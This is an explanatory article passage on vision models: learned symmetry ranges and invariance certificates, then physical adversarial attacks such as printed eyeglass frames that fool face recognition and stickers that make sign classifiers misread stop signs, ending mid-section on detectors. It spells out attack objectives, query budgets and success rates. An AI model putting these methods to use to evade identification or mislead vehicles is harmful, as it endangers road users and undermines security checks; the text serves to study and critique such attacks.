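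Augerino learns one θ for the whole dataset, which can't be right for every picture if some digits turn further than others. In *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries*, Urbano and Romero (2024) estimate a separate limit for each picture, called its symmetry boundary, without using labels. In one of their test sets, 0s are always upright, 1s turn by up to 18 degrees either way, 2s by up to 36, and so on, so the true boundary for a 3 is 54 degrees.

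Take a 3 from this set that happens to be tilted by 40 degrees:

- One network turns the picture into a code that is the same for every rotation of this 3. A second network draws a 3 from the code, in a standard pose.
- A third network estimates the angle that turns the standard drawing into the original picture. Training reduces the difference between the turned drawing and the picture. It also adds a penalty for large angles, which moves the standard pose to the middle of the range. If the penalty is the squared angle and the standard pose is off-centre by *c* degrees, the average penalty for tilts spread evenly over ±54 degrees is 54²/3 + c², which is smallest when *c* is 0. The estimated angle for this 3 is then about 40 degrees.
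- The program finds the 45 pictures with the most similar codes, mostly other 3s, and collects their angles without the signs. If these are spread evenly between 0 and θ, their average is θ/2. An average of 27 degrees therefore gives a boundary of 54.
- A final network learns to predict this boundary directly from the picture. The developer can then discard the other three.

Doubling the average is safer than taking the largest angle. If the program misjudged one of the 45 angles as 170 degrees, taking the largest would put the boundary at 170 degrees, while doubling the average would put it at about 60.

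The predicted boundaries were close to the true ones for most classes of digits and clothing. In one test they were less accurate for shirts, probably because some of the nearest neighbours were T-shirts, which were always upright. Turning each picture back to the middle of its range before training an ordinary classifier raised accuracy from 96.8% to 97.2% on the digits in this example, and from 86.5% to 89.1% on one of the clothing sets. The method assumes that the possible angles have a single central peak, and it has trouble with photographs, where two cars are rarely rotated copies of each other.

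The boundary describes how far objects turn in the training pictures, which may differ from how far they can turn before the label changes. In the same test set, 9s turn by up to 162 degrees, and a 9 turned that far looks like a 6 tilted by 18 degrees. Without labels, the method can't detect this problem.

In *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations*, Allingham, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2024) learn a distribution of changes for each picture instead of one angle. They first train a network to map a picture and a randomly transformed copy of it to the same prototype. A second network then learns which transformations of that prototype are common in the data. For a 3, these might be tilts of up to about 40 degrees. An 8 looks the same after a half-turn, so the network can put half the probability near 0 degrees and half near 180. To cover both, a distribution with a single peak would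 also have to include 8s lying on their side. The method handles colour changes as well as rotation, and a developer can use it to generate training pictures with a suitable range of changes for each input. But Allingham and colleagues note that a 6 and a 9 can end up with the same prototype.

### Proving that the answer stays the same

A certificate covers every angle in a range, including those a test on a grid would skip. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. If a classifier reads 90 of 100 signs correctly and the proof succeeds for 60 of those, its certified accuracy is 60%. Its worst-case accuracy may be higher, because a failed proof doesn't mean a harmful change exists.

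Interval bounds can prove invariance for the network itself. If the brightness of a picture may vary by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, a pixel with value 0.5 can have any value from 0.4 to 0.6. A program calculates the lowest and highest possible output of every operation, layer by layer, until it has a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network will answer "stop" at every brightness in that range.

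These ranges are often much too wide. If a filter subtracts one pixel from another and both have value 0.5, the true result is 0 at any brightness, because both pixels change together. The interval calculation treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the brightness range into four equal parts narrows this to between −0.05 and 0.05, but requires four calculations. For a change with six parameters, splitting each parameter's range into four would require 4,096 calculations.

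Rotation is harder because each pixel takes its value from a different place as the angle changes. Over a range of ±30 degrees, a pixel 10 places from the centre takes values from an arc about 10 pixels long. On a handwritten digit, that arc may well run from black to white, so the interval for this pixel covers almost every possible value. The program therefore has to split the range of angles into many tiny ranges.

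Smoothing treats the network as a closed box. The smoothed classifier *g* rotates the picture by many random angles from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, classifies every version with the original network, and returns the most common answer. Assume for now that rotating by one angle and then another is exactly the same as rotating once by their sum. The guarantee is:

If the original network outputs "stop" with probability at least *p* > ½ over the random angles, then *g* outputs "stop" for every rotation of the picture by less than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

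Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof works because rotating the input only moves the centre of the distribution of angles. After a rotation by γ, the probability of "stop" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |γ|/σ), which stays above one half up to the stated limit. With σ = 20 degrees and *p* = 0.9, the limit is about 26 degrees. The program has to estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If the network classifies all of 1,000 random versions as "stop", *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the limit is about 49 degrees. This takes 1,000 classifications for one picture, and the guarantee applies to *g*, not to the original network.

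The assumption about adding angles fails for digital pictures because a rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so the software has to interpolate by averaging neighbouring pixels. Shifts can cause the same error. Shifting a single bright pixel of value 1 half a place to the right turns it into two pixels of 0.5. A second half-place shift produces 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while a single shift of one whole place would have left the pixel sharp. A valid proof for rotation therefore needs an upper bound on the interpolation error for every angle in the range, and a classifier that provably tolerates an error of that size. Brightness changes avoid the problem because two brightness factors multiply, so their logarithms add exactly, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum value.

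Invariance to camera motion is even harder to prove. A proof is possible in principle for a flat sign, but for a solid object it requires a 3D model of the scene and is only as reliable as that model. Pixels can also change abruptly when one object comes into view from behind another.

A certificate of invariance can prove that a classifier is wrong. The arrow on a keep-right sign points down and to the right, so a clockwise tilt of 45 degrees makes it point straight down. If a classifier provably answers "keep right" for every tilt up to 49 degrees, it is too invariant. The certified range has to depend on the sign, as the learned ranges do.

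The table compares the methods. None of the guarantees covers a head turning away from the camera when the system has only one photograph.

| Method | What it guarantees | Changes covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivariant convolution with final pooling** | Same scores | Quarter-turns and mirror images | About four times the computation for quarter-turns, with the same number of weights |
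| **Blurring before subsampling** | Nothing exact | Small shifts | Very little |
| **Choosing positions by content** | Same answer | Circular shifts by whole pixels | Very little |
| **Canonicalisation** | Same answer, if the change is reversible and the search finds the lowest energy | Any change that software can generate | Many candidates per picture, and errors on upright ones |
| **Random or worst-of-*k* training** | Nothing | Any change that software can apply to training pictures | Longer training, and possibly lower accuracy on unchanged pictures |
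| **Learned range for each input** | Nothing | Mainly rotation, also colour | Extra networks, and a range that copies the training data |
| **Interval bounds** | Same answer within the stated range | Changes with few parameters | Many calculations, and proofs that often fail |
| **Smoothing** | Same answer within a calculated limit, at a chosen confidence | Changes whose parameters add up, and rotation with an error bound | Hundreds or thousands of classifications per picture |

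## How do adversarial glasses mislead face recognition?

Ordinary glasses seldom change a good face recogniser's output, but Sharif and colleagues searched for glasses that would. In these white-box attacks, they expressed the attacker's aim as a loss and followed its gradient to choose a colour for every point on the frames. They then printed the pattern on paper and stuck it to a real pair of glasses.

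### Dodging and impersonation

Let *x* be a photograph of the attacker, *r* the change to it, and L(f(x + r), c) the cross-entropy loss for person *c* (minus the logarithm of that person's probability). To pass as a target *t*, the attacker solves

minimise over r: L(f(x + r), t)

This raises the target's probability. An attacker *a* who only wants to avoid her own name solves

minimise over r: −L(f(x + r), a)

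This lowers the probability of her own name, regardless of which name replaces it. Dodging should be easier than impersonation, because in a network that recognizes 143 people, any of the 142 wrong answers is enough for dodging, while impersonation needs one particular answer.

When a system compares face embeddings, an attacker who wants to avoid recognition tries to move her embedding away from that of her own stored photograph. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone tries to move hers close enough to the target's to cross the match threshold.

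### A change too faint to print

Sharif and colleagues first let the search change any pixel on the face. They simulated attacks by 20 of the 2,622 celebrities that Parkhi's network recognises, and every attempt to dodge recognition or impersonate someone else succeeded. The average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would probably not notice.

Such a pattern is very hard to transfer to a real face, because neither printing nor colouring skin is precise enough. When the researchers printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times the size of the change. If the attack needs a point on the cheek to go from 120 to 122, the printed version might scan as 100 or 145.

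The two averages alone don't prove that faint patterns always fail in print, because random errors partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pixels. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, mention an experiment by Kurakin and others in which printed pictures with imperceptible changes still fooled a network. But those changes covered the entire picture, and people would notice someone holding a printed picture in front of her face at a camera.

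### Three additions to the objective

Sharif and colleagues therefore confined the change to the eyeglass frames, where the search could alter the colours by any amount. In digital tests, this restriction barely reduced the attacks' success. Dodging still worked every time on all three of the researchers' networks. Impersonation worked every time on the networks with 10 and 143 people, and in 92% of attempts on the one with 2,622. The researchers suggest that in a network with so many people, other identities lie between some attackers and their targets.

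To make the pattern work on paper as well, they extended the objective:

minimise over r: Σ L(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs of the attacker, and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms. For dodging, −L(f(x + r), a) replaces the loss.

A pattern fitted to a single photograph may depend on how the head was turned. Fitting the pattern to many photographs together favours one that works across small changes of pose and expression. The program also moved and turned the glasses slightly during the search. A later method, expectation over transformation, made this idea systematic.

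The logarithm in the loss affects impersonation and dodging attacks differently. In impersonation, if a pattern gives the target a probability of 0.9 in one photograph and 0.05 in another, the photographs add 0.1 and 3.0 to the sum, so the search gains most by improving the pattern on the photograph where it still fails. In dodging, if the wearer's probability is 0.5 in one photograph and 0.001 in another, the photographs contribute −0.7 and −6.9. The search can keep lowering the sum by reducing the wearer's probability further in the second photograph, which the network already misclassifies.

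**Total variation.** Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and speckled glasses look odd. The second term therefore adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

In a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 and the gradual rise 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 each have a total variation of 1. The term therefore allows a clean edge between two patches of colour and mainly discourages rapid alternation.

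**Non-printability score.** A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. If *P* is a set of colours that the printer can produce, the score of a pixel with colour *q* is the product of its distances to all of them:

NPS(q) = Π |q − p|, over every p in P

A printable colour has a distance of zero to itself, so its score is zero. A nonzero score is only a rough guide to how close a colour is to a printable one. For example, if a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.3 scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024. A pixel of 1.0 scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, although it is closer to a printable grey. The score of the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores.

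### Three wearers and two networks

Three of the researchers wore the printed glasses in front of a camera in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. They attacked the networks that recognize 10 and 143 people, and chose whom to impersonate at random.

The table shows the percentage of photographs in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability exceeds 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger.

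| Network and wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 people, wearer A** | 100 | Milla Jovovich | 88 | 48 |
| **10 people, wearer B** | 97 | Wearer C | 88 | 75 |
| **10 people, wearer C** | 80 | Clive Owen | 16 | 0 |
| **143 people, wearer A** | 100 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| **143 people, wearer B** | 100 | Colin Powell | 16 | 0 |
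| **143 people, wearer C** | 100 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

Wearer C, the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, needed larger frames for both of his attacks on the smaller network.

Dodging was indeed easier than impersonation, which depended heavily on the pair of people. The smaller network usually took wearer A, a white man in his forties, for a white actress of about the same age, but wearer B, a South Asian woman of 24, rarely passed as Colin Powell, who was 79. Six pairs are too few to show what makes a target difficult. The larger network was not harder to fool, since two of the three impersonations on it succeeded in every photograph.

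The threshold cut the average impersonation rate from 68% to 54% and stopped both weak impersonations. At 0.85, the smaller network accepted no ordinary impostors in the test data, but it accepted only 92% of genuine photographs. For the larger network, a threshold strict enough to exclude every impostor would have accepted only 41% of genuine photographs. A strict threshold also helps a dodger, because the system rejects uncertain matches.

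### Glasses that resemble real designs

In 2016 the researchers had not tested whether people would find the glasses suspicious. Total variation makes a pattern smooth, but a smooth pattern can still look strange, and no simple formula defines an ordinary pair of glasses. Sharif and colleagues therefore trained a network, the generator, to design the patterns in the 2019 work. It turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture G(z) of patterned glasses. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these pictures from about 8,300 real designs that the researchers had found on the web. The generator has to fool both the discriminator and the face recogniser:

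minimise over the generator's weights: Loss_G − κ · Σ Loss_F(x + G(z))

Loss_G is low when the discriminator classifies the generated glasses as real. For dodging, Loss_F is the total probability assigned to everyone else minus the probability *p* assigned to the wearer. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 − 2p. Loss_F can't exceed 1, so lowering *p* from 0.001 to zero barely increases it, unlike the loss in the search with the logarithm. The researchers chose this loss because training converged faster with it.

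In an online study, 301 people judged whether eyeglass patterns were real designs or made by an algorithm. They marked the real designs as real 61% of the time, the generator's designs 47%, and designs from the 2016 method a little over 30%. The best 14% of the generated patterns for printed glasses did as well as the better half of the real ones. But the participants saw only flat pictures of glasses, all of one shape, with nobody wearing them. They also knew that some were artificial, which probably made them more suspicious than passers-by would be.

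The researchers tested the printed glasses on three wearers and four networks. The wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, and the researchers classified every third frame of the video. The new glasses achieved dodging in an average of 97% of these frames, against 67% for the 2016 method. For impersonation, the averages were 68% and 31%. The older method never hid the former wearer C from three of the four networks, even though the training pictures now showed everyone both with and without glasses. His habit of wearing glasses therefore can't fully explain his trouble in 2016.

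The published impersonation rates make the new method look more successful than it was. When an impersonation failed, usually because the pattern contained colours too extreme to print, the researchers drew another target. They tried 22 targets for the 12 combinations of wearer and network. The averages cover only the final 12 targets, which they kept because the new method worked on them at least to some extent. With a strict threshold, the method's success rate on those 12 fell from 68% to about 37%.

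Changes in lighting made little difference once the generator had trained on them. With a lamp to one side set to five brightness levels, ranging from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, dodging worked in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%. For one wearer, leaving lighting out of the training cut the success rate of dodging from 88% to 40%. Head pose mattered more. On the two networks built on Parkhi's, each degree the wearer turned left, right, up or down multiplied the odds of success by 0.94, so turning 10 degrees roughly halved them. On the two smaller and less accurate networks, built on a program called OpenFace, looking up or down helped the attacker.

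The generator can also learn from photographs of many people at once and design glasses for strangers. After training on 100 people, it produced sets of ten pairs in which 92% of the remaining people could find at least one that hid them from one network, and 94% could find one that hid them from the other. Five pairs made from photographs of only five people were enough for more than half. An attacker could make a few pairs and hand them out. But this test was digital, with the glasses drawn onto one photograph of each person. These glasses also looked less real, and participants in the user study judged them real 38% of the time.

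The printed glasses worked less well on a network they were not designed for. Glasses that hid a wearer from Parkhi's design also hid the wearer from OpenFace in 44% to 52% of video frames. Glasses that hid a wearer from OpenFace also hid the wearer from Parkhi's design in 20% to 28% of frames. The first result is partly due to how easily glasses of any kind confused OpenFace. In digital tests, glasses with patterns not designed as attacks caused it to misidentify the wearer 14% to 22% of the time.

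### One match or a hundred misses

Whether a success rate is high enough depends on what the wearer wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a lecture on these experiments, Bauer considers an attack that works in 90% of video frames. He says it succeeds completely at a laptop's face logon, where one match is enough, but fails completely at a political protest, where the wearer has to stay unrecognised the whole time.

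His claim holds if each video frame is an independent trial. Someone wearing glasses that work in 90% of frames has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of fooling the system at least once in three frames, but only about a 0.003% chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of going unrecognised in all of 100 frames. With the later glasses, which averaged 97%, the chance over 100 frames is about 5%. For an even chance, the glasses would have to work in 99.3% of frames.

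A weak impersonation can also get an intruder through a door. With a success rate of 16% per photograph, an intruder has an 83% chance of at least one match in ten attempts. Sharif and colleagues point out that this could defeat a system that doesn't limit the number of attempts. But neither of their two weak impersonations ever crossed the threshold, so a system that used it would probably have kept those intruders out however often they tried.

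Successive video frames are not independent. If the glasses fail only when the wearer looks down, she can stay hidden for an hour by keeping her head up. If an impersonation fails because of the light in the room, it may fail ten times in a row. Detection also depends on the operator's rule for raising an alarm. A system that raises one after a single match will catch nearly every dodger, but it will also raise many false alarms. A system that waits until half of the frames match will rarely flag someone it recognises in 10% of them.

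### Commercial services and phones

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial online service. They uploaded their training photographs of the same ten people, and the service trained a recogniser whose internals they could not see. For each picture it returned only its three best guesses with their scores. Glasses in random colours were enough for dodging in several pictures. For impersonation, a search program tried batches of patterns and moved towards those that raised the target's score. If the target was not among the three guesses, the program targeted another person first. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, well within the service's free allowance of 50,000 a month. The researchers drew the glasses onto digital pictures and never printed them, so they did not test whether the attack works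 through a camera.

Most later work has not tested attacks on finished products. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers. Usually, people wear the printed object in a laboratory, and the researchers submit the photographs to an open model or to a service such as Face++, Microsoft Azure or Tencent. The survey names only four papers that tested attacks on complete systems, including face unlock on the iPhone 11, Samsung Galaxy S10 and Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro. Those phones date from 2019, so success against them would be weak evidence that the attacks work on phones sold now.

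A complete system gives the attacker less feedback. A locked phone shows only that the face did not match, whereas Face++ returned scores that guided the attacker's search.

### Phone screens, foreheads and face paint

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tried other surfaces than glasses. All three were dodging attacks:

- Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, showed a pattern on a phone that volunteers held near their mouths in front of a commercial face recognition camera. They had computed the pattern on three open models, so this was a transfer attack.
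- Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed one patch for everybody's forehead. Their search used only the similarity scores of ArcFace, a widely used open model, and they then tried the patch on FaceNet as well. The wearers walked towards a camera.
- Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes or chevrons on people's faces and took 1,120 photographs in five poses, under good and constant light. They tested ten open models.

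| Surface | System | People | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone screen** | Commercial camera | 5 | Dodging in 48% or 56% of attempts, for two versions | 24% to 28% for earlier patterns |
| **Forehead patch** | ArcFace, used in the search | 10 | 63% to 72% of video frames misidentified | None |
| **Forehead patch** | FaceNet, not used in the search | 10 | 92% to 99% of video frames misidentified | None |
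| **Face paint, best pattern** | Ten open models | 20 | Average accuracy 80.2% | 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern |

The phone-screen result is the most relevant to products in use, because the researchers knew nothing about the camera's software. The camera still detected a face but no longer gave the right name. The test was small, with only five volunteers. The researchers argue that a screen makes total variation unnecessary and that patterns transfer better without it, but the version with total variation did better on the camera and on both of the other systems they tried. At an office door, this attack only locks out an authorized employee. It would be more useful against a watch-list camera, though a phone held in front of the mouth is easy to notice.

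The forehead patch worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, the model used to design it, which is unusual for a transfer attack. A likely reason is that FaceNet is easy to confuse. In digital tests, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the face made 68% of FaceNet's matches fail, compared with 6% of ArcFace's. The results for real wearers include no comparison with a bare forehead or a plain patch, so we can't tell how many of the errors the pattern caused. It is also unclear whether all the tests took place indoors, because Kaznacheev and colleagues list results for outdoor daylight but describe the tests as indoor only.

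Their search needed 10,000 to 20,000 queries. They report that the free tier of Microsoft's service allows 20 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. At the default paid rate of ten requests a second, the same number would take about 17 minutes. These limits slow an attacker down, but one who is willing to pay can still complete the search.

The face paint worked much better against some models than others. Accuracy fell to 49% and 55% on two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on five of the ten models, including all three transformers. The researchers had expected a much larger effect. When they used an image generator to paint the same pattern onto photographs, average accuracy dropped to 26%, compared with 80% when the paint was on real faces. The simulation was still useful for comparing patterns. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint made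 two photographs of the same person less similar for every model, but often not by enough to fall below the threshold for a match.

Several of their participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their iPhones while they wore the paint, but nobody measured how often this happened. The researchers suspect that the phone's threshold is very strict, because letting a stranger in is worse than asking the owner to try again. If so, the failures are not evidence that the paint would help someone impersonate the owner, since a strict threshold makes impersonation harder.

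In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide a face, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report that researchers have also tried eye shadow, medical bandages, fabric masks, projected light and infrared lasers. They conclude that the field still consists largely of demonstrations on single devices and lacks common tests with video, several kinds of sensor and varied lighting.

### Is there a live person in front of the camera?

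Besides matching faces, many systems run presentation-attack detection, also called liveness detection, which tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes software that looks for unnatural textures and noise, or for signs of life such as blinking, and that may ask the user to move. An international standard defines two error rates for this detection: the share of attacks accepted as genuine, and the share of genuine users rejected as attacks. Lowering one usually raises the other, as with the errors controlled by the match threshold.

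An impersonator has to pass both the face match and the liveness check. If the glasses defeat the face match in half of all attempts and the liveness check misses one attack in ten, about 5% of attempts succeed, provided the two checks fail independently.

Glasses should be harder for a liveness check to detect than a mask, because the wearer blinks, moves and has a face with real depth, and most of the skin remains visible. But glossy printed paper is the kind of texture that such software examines. The 2016 and 2019 experiments did not test the printed glasses against a liveness check, so they don't show which of these matters more. Researchers have reported physical attacks that passed both the liveness check and the face match, in some cases on commercial products.

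The check affects a dodger differently. If it flags her, the door stays shut or a guard comes over, so she loses the anonymity she wanted even though the system never identified her.

### Hiding from cameras for privacy

Some people who are not criminals also want to avoid recognition, such as the shoppers Sharif and colleagues mention, who object to face recognition in stores. Someone who goes unrecognised while wearing odd glasses can plausibly blame the software, which is harder for someone wearing a ski mask. A thief could use the glasses in the same way and give the same excuse.

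Dodging also has a drawback for people with honest motives. In the 2016 experiments, the network always chose a name from its list, so it identified a successful dodger as someone else. Wei and colleagues require a privacy method to keep the altered face from matching its owner or anyone else. A threshold helps because it lets the system return no name.

Another way to avoid blaming a stranger is to prevent the system from finding a face. Sharif and colleagues tried this digitally on Viola-Jones, then the most widely used face detector. By changing pixels on the face, they hid 19 of 20 people, but the changes averaged 16 units per pixel and were often noticeable. When they added accessories such as a blond wig, a winter hat and glasses before changing the pixels, they hid all 20, and the average change fell to 3 units. They did not test these disguises on real people.

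Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed their face paint for protests and other public events. They concede that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity, and they aim only to make mass surveillance more expensive. A modest drop in accuracy gives one marcher little protection from a camera that follows her down the street, because each video frame is another chance to recognize her. If thousands of people wore the paint, though, it might still cause many missed matches.

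## How do stickers make a classifier misread a street sign?

A pattern on a road sign has to work while the camera moves. The people who tested the printed glasses in 2016 stood at a fixed distance from the camera, but a car drives towards a sign. The sign may be 20 pixels wide in one frame and 200 pixels wide a few seconds later, and a pattern tuned to one photograph can easily fail in another.

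Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested the detector YOLO on small printed stop signs at different distances. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective of three attacks. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. This is weak evidence that distance makes the pattern less effective, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres too. Distance also doesn't weaken every pattern. One attack computed on a sign classifier produced coarser patterns, which were more effective at 1.5 metres than at half a metre.

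Fine patterns disappear with distance because each camera pixel records the average brightness of the area it covers. Suppose a checkerboard has squares of brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and each square fills exactly one pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two squares of each kind and records 0.5, so the image is plain grey.

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. They thought that if no one could, adversarial examples might be little more than a curiosity.

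### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem for classifiers by including the camera's movement in the attacker's objective. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for an altered image *x′* that does well on average over many viewing conditions:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

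Here *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of distance or lighting, and E is the average over the range of transformations the attacker chose. P is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. The function *d* measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At every step, the program draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each, and changes the image in the direction that most improves the objective on average.

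Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and has two candidate sticker patterns. The table shows hypothetical values for the probability the classifier assigns to "speed limit" with each pattern under four viewing conditions.

| Viewing condition | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| **Near, from the front** | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| **Near, from the side** | 0.30 | 0.70 |
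| **Far, from the front** | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| **Far, from the side** | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **Average probability** | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| **Average logarithm** | −1.46 | −0.34 |

Pattern A works better in the best condition, so an attacker who tested only that photograph would choose it. Pattern B has the better average, so it is the better choice if both patterns change the sign's appearance equally.

As with the glasses, the logarithm penalises a pattern that fails badly in any one condition. A third pattern with probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 would have an average probability of 0.75, which is higher than B's, but it would lose to B because its average logarithm would be −1.15. The outcome also depends on how often the attacker expects each condition. If nine in ten photographs were taken near the sign and from the front, and the rest were spread evenly over the other three conditions, A would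 narrowly beat B.

The method also works for solid objects. In a computer-drawn image of an object in a given pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface, plus a constant. The program can therefore calculate how repainting the surface would change the image. Athalye and colleagues designed 200 surfaces for ten 3D models, each surface intended to make the classifier Inception-v3 report a randomly chosen class. On average, it reported that class in 83.4% of random views, compared with 96.4% for flat images.

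They then had two of the objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. Inception-v3 classified a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in only 2. It classified a baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly. Two objects are a small sample, but they show that an error can persist as the camera moves around an object.

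Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack persist across a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change. The attacker also has to simulate the real conditions accurately. *ShapeShifter*, a later attack on stop signs, used the same method, and *Talk Proposal* (2019), by its developers, reports that they often had to go back and forth between designing, printing and testing.

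### The objective behind the stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and their co-workers developed Robust Physical Perturbations for road signs at about the same time. Their program looks for a pattern δ that solves

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

*M* is the mask, a grid with ones where the pattern may appear and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by *M* erases the pattern outside the permitted area. Attacks on digital images often change the background as well, but an attacker can't alter the sky behind a real road sign, and the background changes as the car moves.

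The last term is an average over pictures *xᵢ* of the sign. The alignment function *Tᵢ* gives the pattern the same position, size and slant as the sign in each picture, so if the sign is turned to the left, the pattern is too. The loss *J* is low when the classifier *f* gives the attacker's target answer *y**.

Athalye and colleagues simulated all their viewing conditions. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added synthetic changes in cropping, brightness and shape. They argue that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects. One of the other two terms in the objective, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern small. The second keeps its colours printable, using the non-printability score from the work on glasses.

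The researchers used the mask in two ways to make people overlook the pattern. For a poster, the mask covers the whole sign, and a large λ keeps the changes faint, so the sign looks like a faded stop sign. For stickers, the pattern can be bold, but the mask confines it to shapes that people are used to seeing on signs. One mask spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE" like graffiti, and another was a few blocks that could pass for street art. The position of the stickers also affected the result, and the researchers' explanation is that some parts of a sign matter more to the classifier than others.

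### Results in the laboratory and from a car

The researchers attacked two street-sign classifiers. The LISA classifier recognised 17 kinds of sign and had a test accuracy of 91%, while the GTSRB classifier had a test accuracy of 95.7%. The researchers had no German stop signs for their experiments, so they replaced the stop signs in the GTSRB dataset with American ones.

For the laboratory tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the target answer and had classified a clean sign correctly from the same position. For the road tests, they started about 75 metres from the sign, drove towards it at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth video frame. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the classifier gave the target answer.

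| Classifier | Pattern | Target answer | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LISA** | Stop sign poster | Speed limit 45 | 100 | 100 |
| **LISA** | Art stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 45 | 100 | 84.8 |
| **LISA** | Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 45 | 66.7 | No result |
| **LISA** | Right-turn warning poster, arrow altered | Stop | 73.3 | No result |
| **GTSRB** | Art stickers on a stop sign | Speed limit 80 | 80 | 87.5 |

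The best-known results, 100% and 84.8%, therefore come from the less accurate classifier. In the laboratory, the attack also succeeded only narrowly from some positions. From 1.5 metres away at 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The laboratory test used only 15 positions, so one changed answer would move the result by almost 7 percentage points.

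On the GTSRB classifier, the stickers worked better from the car than in the laboratory. This is probably because all three laboratory failures were within 5 metres of the sign, while a video that starts 75 metres away contains many more frames taken from farther away. A success rate of about 85% would be enough to fool a car that takes a majority vote over several frames, as Eykholt and colleagues expected self-driving cars to do. But they tested each pattern on only two consecutive videos, on a straight track.

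The classifier never read the altered right-turn warning correctly, even when the attack failed to produce its target answer, "stop". In those four photographs, it answered "yield" or "added lane".

The experiments compared stickered signs only with clean ones, so they don't show whether ordinary stickers of the same size would have worked as well. The consistency of the wrong answer is some evidence that the pattern mattered, since random stickers would be unlikely to produce "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. The method also worked on objects other than signs. A sticker made Inception-v3 classify a microwave as a phone in 90% of photographs.

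The main limitation is that the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they later tried looser, partly random crops, the art stickers made the LISA classifier give the target answer in 70% of pictures and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. For the GTSRB classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

### The dispute about detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that cars don't receive neatly cropped pictures of signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

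They give several reasons why a classifier that receives close crops is easier to attack:

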